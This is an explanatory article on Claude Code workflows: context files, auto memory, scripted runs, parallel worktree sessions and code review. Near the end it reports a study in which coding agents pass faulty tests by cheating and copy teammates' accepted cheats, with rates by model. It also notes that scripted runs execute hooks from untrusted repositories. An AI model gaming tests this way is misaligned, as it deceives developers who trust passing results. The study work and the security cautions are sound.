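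This suggests a better reason for Cherny's advice to keep CLAUDE.md short. A line such as "always run the full test suite" takes up almost no space, but Claude may act on it in every session, including those where it wastes time. Anthropic gives another reason, which is that Claude may follow instructions less closely when the file is longer than 200 lines. McMillan found no sign of this in files of 25 to 500 lines, but the rule tested was to add a comment, and a harder rule might give a different result.

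A good context file can save some of the time an agent spends, though that time isn't always wasted. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex up to 17 tasks from three Python repositories, with 288 evaluated runs in total. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex solved 59% without one and 57% with one. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents made mistakes in design or detail that no fact from a context file would have prevented.

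The file in one of the three repositories, opshin, included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks and isn't statistically significant, but the mechanism is easy to believe, because the short warning gave Claude a fact it would otherwise have had to discover by waiting.

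Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, found a larger saving. They had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from ten repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the median output fell by 17%. The tasks were different from those used by Gloaguen and colleagues, whose findings look like the opposite. Each change was at most 100 lines long, and Lulla and colleagues chose repositories whose files described the project, its structure and its conventions. They didn't test whether the code was correct, and only looked over 50 of the results to make sure they weren't empty or random.

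Context files may still be useful despite these results. Khatri's experiment was so small that it had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-point improvement. Both tests of correctness used only Python, which models know very well, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted a repository's other documentation, generated files improved success by 2.7% on average, so a poorly documented project may have more to gain. Most importantly, teams want more from these files than code that passes tests. If CLAUDE.md tells Claude to use the team's own date functions and Claude writes new ones that work, the code will pass the tests, but a reviewer will still send it back.

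### Automatic notes and shorter instructions

By July 2026, Anthropic no longer recommended the # shortcut. Claude now writes notes for itself, a feature Anthropic calls auto memory. The notes record the user's preferences, corrections, facts about ongoing work, and where to find things outside the project. Claude Code keeps them in a folder under ~/.claude/projects, with an index called MEMORY.md. At the start of each conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever is less, and Claude opens individual notes when it needs them.

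These notes stay on one machine. If a developer tells Claude that the tests need a local database, Claude will remember this for that developer, but a colleague will have to find it out again. Someone still has to add the fact to CLAUDE.md, or ask Claude to add it, for the team to get the benefit that Cherny emphasised in 2025.

Anthropic has also shortened Claude Code's system prompt, the built-in text sent to the model before anything from the user. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes removing over 80% of it for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. Anthropic replaced an instruction to write no comments by default, which was wrong for some users and some code, with one to match the surrounding code. Thariq Shihipar, who wrote the article, had found sessions in which the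 system prompt, the project's instructions and the user's request contradicted one another, and the model had to work out which to follow.

Cat Wu said in Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) that the cut doesn't apply to older models, which still get the full prompt. A team that uses a cheaper or older model for routine work may therefore need to keep instructions that the newest models can do without.

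A project's CLAUDE.md should contain facts that even a very capable model can't guess. Anthropic now recommends briefly describing the repository and devoting most of the file to the repository's pitfalls. Cherny's 2025 list of what to include had "architectural decisions" and "important files", but the /doctor command now proposes cutting directory layouts and architecture overviews, which Claude can work out from the code. The newer advice fits the evidence better, since Gloaguen and colleagues found that overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) likewise argues that newer models need less guidance on procedure, and describes how the files grow when people add a rule after each mistake and never remove one.

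Cherny later went further at Y Combinator's Startup School, the day after Opus 5 came out. He recommended that Claude Code users delete their CLAUDE.md, skills and hooks every six months, then work without them and restore an instruction only when Claude keeps failing in the same place. (Skills are instructions that Claude loads only when a task needs them.) Huxiu's *对话Claude Code之父* (2026), a Chinese translation of the talk, appeared on 25 August, but he probably spoke in July, as Anthropic was already writing about Opus 5 on 24 July. In the translation he recommends deleting "quantum D", evidently another mishearing of CLAUDE.md. Hills, in *delete your claudemd*, quotes the advice in English as "every 6 months delete your Claude MD".

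Anthropic does something similar with each new model, removing the system prompt and putting it back line by line while running evaluations to see what each line does. Most users have no such evaluations. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point change in success rate would take 120 to 200 tasks, so someone who deletes CLAUDE.md and works without it for a week will notice a repeated, obvious failure but not a modest decline.

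Deleting hooks is also riskier than deleting advice. If a team removes a paragraph about code style, the worst result is probably untidy code, and the team can recover the old text from git. But a hook may be the only thing that stops Claude from changing a production database, so waiting for repeated failures before restoring it could damage the database.

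## Parallel sessions, scripted use and the forecast about code editors

The practices so far assume one person working at a terminal with one copy of Claude. Cherny spent the last few minutes of his talk on two other ways to use Claude Code. A script can start it with nobody watching, and one developer can run several copies at once.

### Claude Code as a command in a script

Typing `claude` opens a conversation. If the developer adds `-p` and a prompt, Claude Code does the task, prints the answer and exits. This command is the simplest form of the SDK that Anthropic released on the day of the talk. Cherny compared it to a Unix utility, a small program whose output can become the input of another. Anthropic was already using it for incident response and for continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of code changes.

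Suppose a build fails overnight and leaves a long log. A script could run this:

```
cat build.log | claude -p "Why did this build fail?" > reason.txt
```

The first part prints the log. The vertical bar, or pipe, sends that text to Claude Code instead of to the screen. Claude Code puts the log and the question into the context window and runs its usual loop, so Claude may also read source files that the log mentions. The > sign saves the answer in reason.txt, where the team can read it in the morning.

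If another program will use the answer, the script can ask for JSON, a text format with labelled fields. The answer is then in a field called "result", next to the session's ID and an estimated cost. Anthropic's documentation also explains how to require particular fields, such as the name of the file that broke the build. The script can then read that name directly, look up who last changed the file and message them.

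One of Cherny's examples was a giant log from a cloud storage folder. Claude Code now rejects piped input above 10 MB, so a script would have to save a larger log to a file and give the file's location in the prompt.

Usually nobody is there to answer permission prompts during a scripted run, so Claude Code blocks any action that would trigger a prompt unless the developer has allowed it in advance. But `claude -p` still runs the hooks and connects the MCP servers that a project's files specify, even in a folder the user has never trusted. A script that downloads strangers' repositories for Claude to review could therefore run a stranger's commands. For scripts, Anthropic recommends the `--bare` option, which skips hooks and MCP servers. It also skips CLAUDE.md, so the script has to supply any project instructions that Claude needs.

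Anthropic's April 2025 guide, which Cherny wrote, shows how to use the command for large jobs, such as moving 2,000 files to a different web framework. Claude first writes a list of the files. A script then calls `claude -p` once for each file, allows it only to edit and commit, and tells it to reply OK or FAIL. The guide suggests running the script several times and improving the prompt. Because Claude is judging its own work, the new files still need tests even when it replies OK.

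### Labelling issues in Claude Code's own repository

When someone reports a problem in Claude Code's public repository, GitHub starts Claude Code with a saved slash command. Claude reads and labels the report, which Cherny said saves the team a lot of time. According to ClaudSkills' *Triage GitHub issues with body-first evidence checks*, the command has Claude check that the report concerns the product, look for duplicates and use only permitted labels. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) calls this kind of job the "hello world" of automated agent workflows, after the tiny program beginners write first.

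Labelling is a good job to start with because a wrong label usually does little harm, though that depends on what else uses the labels. Claude Code's repository also had an ordinary script that closed issues some time after they received a label such as "stale". According to a note Anthropic left in the code history when it fixed the problem, the script ignored comments posted after the label, so it closed active issues even when users had replied to the warning. It helps to check which other programs act on the result before automating a step that looks harmless.

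### Three tasks side by side

Two Claude sessions in the same folder can interfere with each other. If both edit the same file, one may overwrite the other's changes. Even if they edit different files, one session's tests can fail because of the other's half-finished work, and that session may then try to fix code the other is still writing.

Developers avoid this by giving each session its own folder. They can make several checkouts, each a full copy of the repository, or use git worktrees, which are extra working folders attached to the same repository. Each worktree has its own files and branch (a separate line of changes), but they all share one history. In May 2025, developers had to set up worktrees by hand, and Cherny said his team was working to make this easier. Now `claude --worktree`, followed by a name, creates a worktree and starts a session in it.

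Suppose a developer has three tasks in the shop repository: fixing the checkout button, limiting login attempts and adding a page that exports orders.

1. The developer opens three terminal tabs and starts Claude in a new worktree in each. All three begin from the same version of the code.
2. In the first tab, the developer describes the button problem. While Claude investigates, the developer goes to the other two tabs and asks for a plan in each.
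3. The button is fixed. The developer reads the change, tries it and merges it. By now both plans have been waiting for ten minutes. The developer corrects one, and approves both.
4. Claude finishes the export page, and the developer reviews and merges it.
5. Claude finishes the login limit. This branch and the export page both added a setting at the same place in server/config.ts, so git reports a merge conflict. The developer tells Claude to bring in the latest code, keep both settings and run the tests again.

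The worktrees kept the sessions apart while they worked, but the conflict still appeared at the merge. Git also detects only overlapping edits. If the login session had renamed a function that the export page calls from another file, Git could have merged both branches without reporting a conflict, and the export page would have stopped working. Each branch would have passed its own tests, so the tests need to run again on the combined code.

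Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents* recommends choosing parallel tasks that touch different files. Tasks that share files should run one after another in a single session.

Worktrees also don't separate sessions completely. If the developer copies the same database settings into all three, the sessions may change the same test data. According to Anthropic's documentation, telling Claude Code to stop asking about a bash command in one worktree normally applies to the whole repository. Claude Code stops a session from using its editing tool on the main folder, but this check doesn't catch an ordinary command that copies a file there.

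### From one session to thousands of agents

At the time of the talk, power users inside and outside Anthropic ran many sessions in copies of the same repository. Cherny called himself "sort of a Claude normie" and said he usually had one Claude running, perhaps with a few tabs open for different repositories.

By January 2026 he had become one of them. InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* describes him running five sessions on his laptop, each in its own checkout, and another five to ten on Anthropic's website. He abandoned 10–20% of the sessions because something unexpected happened. The team's top tip in *Tips on Claude Code* (February 2026) was to run three to five worktrees at once. Most of the team preferred worktrees, though Cherny still used checkouts.

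In May 2026, Cherny said in a podcast that he describes what he wants and that one Claude writes prompts for his other Claudes. Huxiu's *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, adds that a person still has to set the direction at the end of the chain. In June he said that he hadn't written a line of code by hand for eight months, so he must have stopped around October 2025.

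The largest numbers come from Huxiu's August summary of Cherny's Startup School talk. It describes a feature called Dynamic Workflows that can coordinate thousands of agents, though this doesn't mean Cherny runs that many on a typical day. It also describes 20 to 30 automated routines that run every day at Anthropic to delete unused code, add tests and merge duplicated code.

Models had meanwhile become able to do much longer tasks. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. A developer may as well wait for an agent that needs only a few minutes, but has much more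 reason to start another if the first can work alone for hours.

But a time horizon of 27 hours also means the model fails about half the tasks of that length. The figure comes from tasks whose answers a program can check, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole. The November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So a developer running ten long sessions may get ten results that pass their tests and still have to work out which, if any, are good.

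### Review becomes the bottleneck

Cherny said much the same at a conference in June 2026. In Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026), he said the bottleneck had shifted from writing code to reviewing it.

Suppose Claude works on each task for 60 minutes and the developer spends another 20 writing the prompt, answering questions and reviewing the result. With one session, the developer finishes a task every 80 minutes. With four, the developer is busy the whole time and finishes one every 20 minutes, four times as many. A fifth session would only add to the code waiting for review. A faster model wouldn't help either, because the developer would still need 20 minutes per task. To finish more, the developer would have to spend less time on each task, by reviewing less carefully or getting help.

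This calculation leaves out the effort of switching between tasks, so the real limit is probably lower. Anthropic suggests starting with two or three sessions and adding more only while review keeps up. That is more cautious than its *Claude Code power user tips*, which call running three to five sessions the biggest productivity gain available. Both recommendations come from the company that sells the tool, and neither is based on an experiment comparing one session with five. Review time and bugs grew faster than individual output in the Faros AI data, which is a reason for caution, although the data concern AI coding in general.

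At Anthropic, several Claude agents with different personas and perspectives work together to help review code. Cherny said that with this approach "we catch pretty much every bug". This claim is hard to assess because nobody can count the bugs that both the agents and the users have missed.

Anthropic's own practice is more careful than that quotation. In July 2026, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar told Willison that an automated reviewer checks every pull request, but that critical parts of Claude Code, such as the system prompt, have code owners who must approve any change. For less critical code, Claude's review can be enough. Wu said getting that far took more than six months. People reviewed everything at first, and the team stopped human review only for files where the automated reviewer was catching all the issues. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases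 that later versions of the reviewer must catch.

Another approach is to require evidence before a person looks at anything. Bun, the program that Claude Code runs on, has a bot that reproduces reported bugs and writes fixes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve*, the bot opens a pull request only if its new test fails on the old version of Bun and passes on the fixed one. This automatically enforces the test-first method from Cherny's guide. The method works well for bugs but is less useful for questions such as whether a new feature is worth having. At the same event in May 2026, Dario Amodei said that the hard-to-verify parts of software engineering, such as design quality and security review, were the bottleneck.

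Anthropic's *Office Hours with Boris Cherny* describes an engineer at the payments company Stripe who merged 600 AI-written pull requests in six months and had to undo only one. That is between four and five per working day, which one person could plausibly review if most were small. However, Anthropic chose the example, and the count of undone changes excludes bugs that were fixed later or that no one has noticed.

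### When agents can see each other's work

Developers who run many agents may also find them less reliable in a group than alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that included a faulty test, which an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. In the main experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated.

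Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Nearly all the cheats they saw were marked as rejected, but the code still showed them how to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat helped a lot, unless the record already listed the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% still cheated.

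By default, sessions in separate worktrees start from the main branch without information about each other, so they have no list of teammates' submissions to copy. Vaid didn't test worktrees, but these sessions seem closer to the agents working alone. The protection is weaker if the sessions exchange findings, which Anthropic now supports with messages between sessions. It also doesn't cover merged code. If a hard-coded answer gets through review, every later worktree will contain it, and Claude may take it as an example of what the team accepts. It therefore makes sense to remove such code from the main branch quickly and to keep rejected attempts out of the material that other agents read.

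The results varied a lot between models. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which is good news for Claude Code's users. But Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

### The end of the IDE?

Cherny built a terminal program partly because people at Anthropic use a variety of editors and partly because models were improving quickly. He thought there was "a good chance" that people would no longer be using IDEs by the end of 2025, and he didn't want to put too much work into a user interface that might soon be useless.

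Anthropic released its editor extensions on the same day, which suggests that the company wasn't relying on his forecast. The release doesn't contradict him, though, because an extension is a way to reach people who still use an editor with fairly little work.

For Cherny the forecast more or less came true, since he stopped writing code by hand before the end of the year. Some others made similar changes, including Niklas Gustavsson, a vice-president of engineering at Spotify, who found he was no longer using an IDE and said he hadn't seen such a change in 30 years in the field. But both men are senior and unusually enthusiastic about these tools, and someone who no longer types code may still open an editor to read it.

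The forecast was wrong about developers in general. Even at Stripe, which Anthropic presents as a model customer, only about 36% of pull requests start as a prompt to Claude Code. The rest may well involve AI too, but that figure doesn't suggest Stripe has given up code editors. Cherny gave no probability beyond "a good chance", so one miss doesn't show that his estimate was unreasonable, only that the change took longer than he thought it might.

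His decision not to tie Claude Code to any one editor has held up better than the date in his forecast, because it let Anthropic also run Claude Code on the web, on phones and in the chat program Slack. But he was too pessimistic about interfaces. By May 2026, Anthropic had redesigned its desktop app with split views and a way to comment on individual changes, both of which help people review code. At Startup School, Cherny said that much of Claude Code's source code had been deleted as the models improved. Most of what remained dealt with safety and permissions, and another large part was the user interface.
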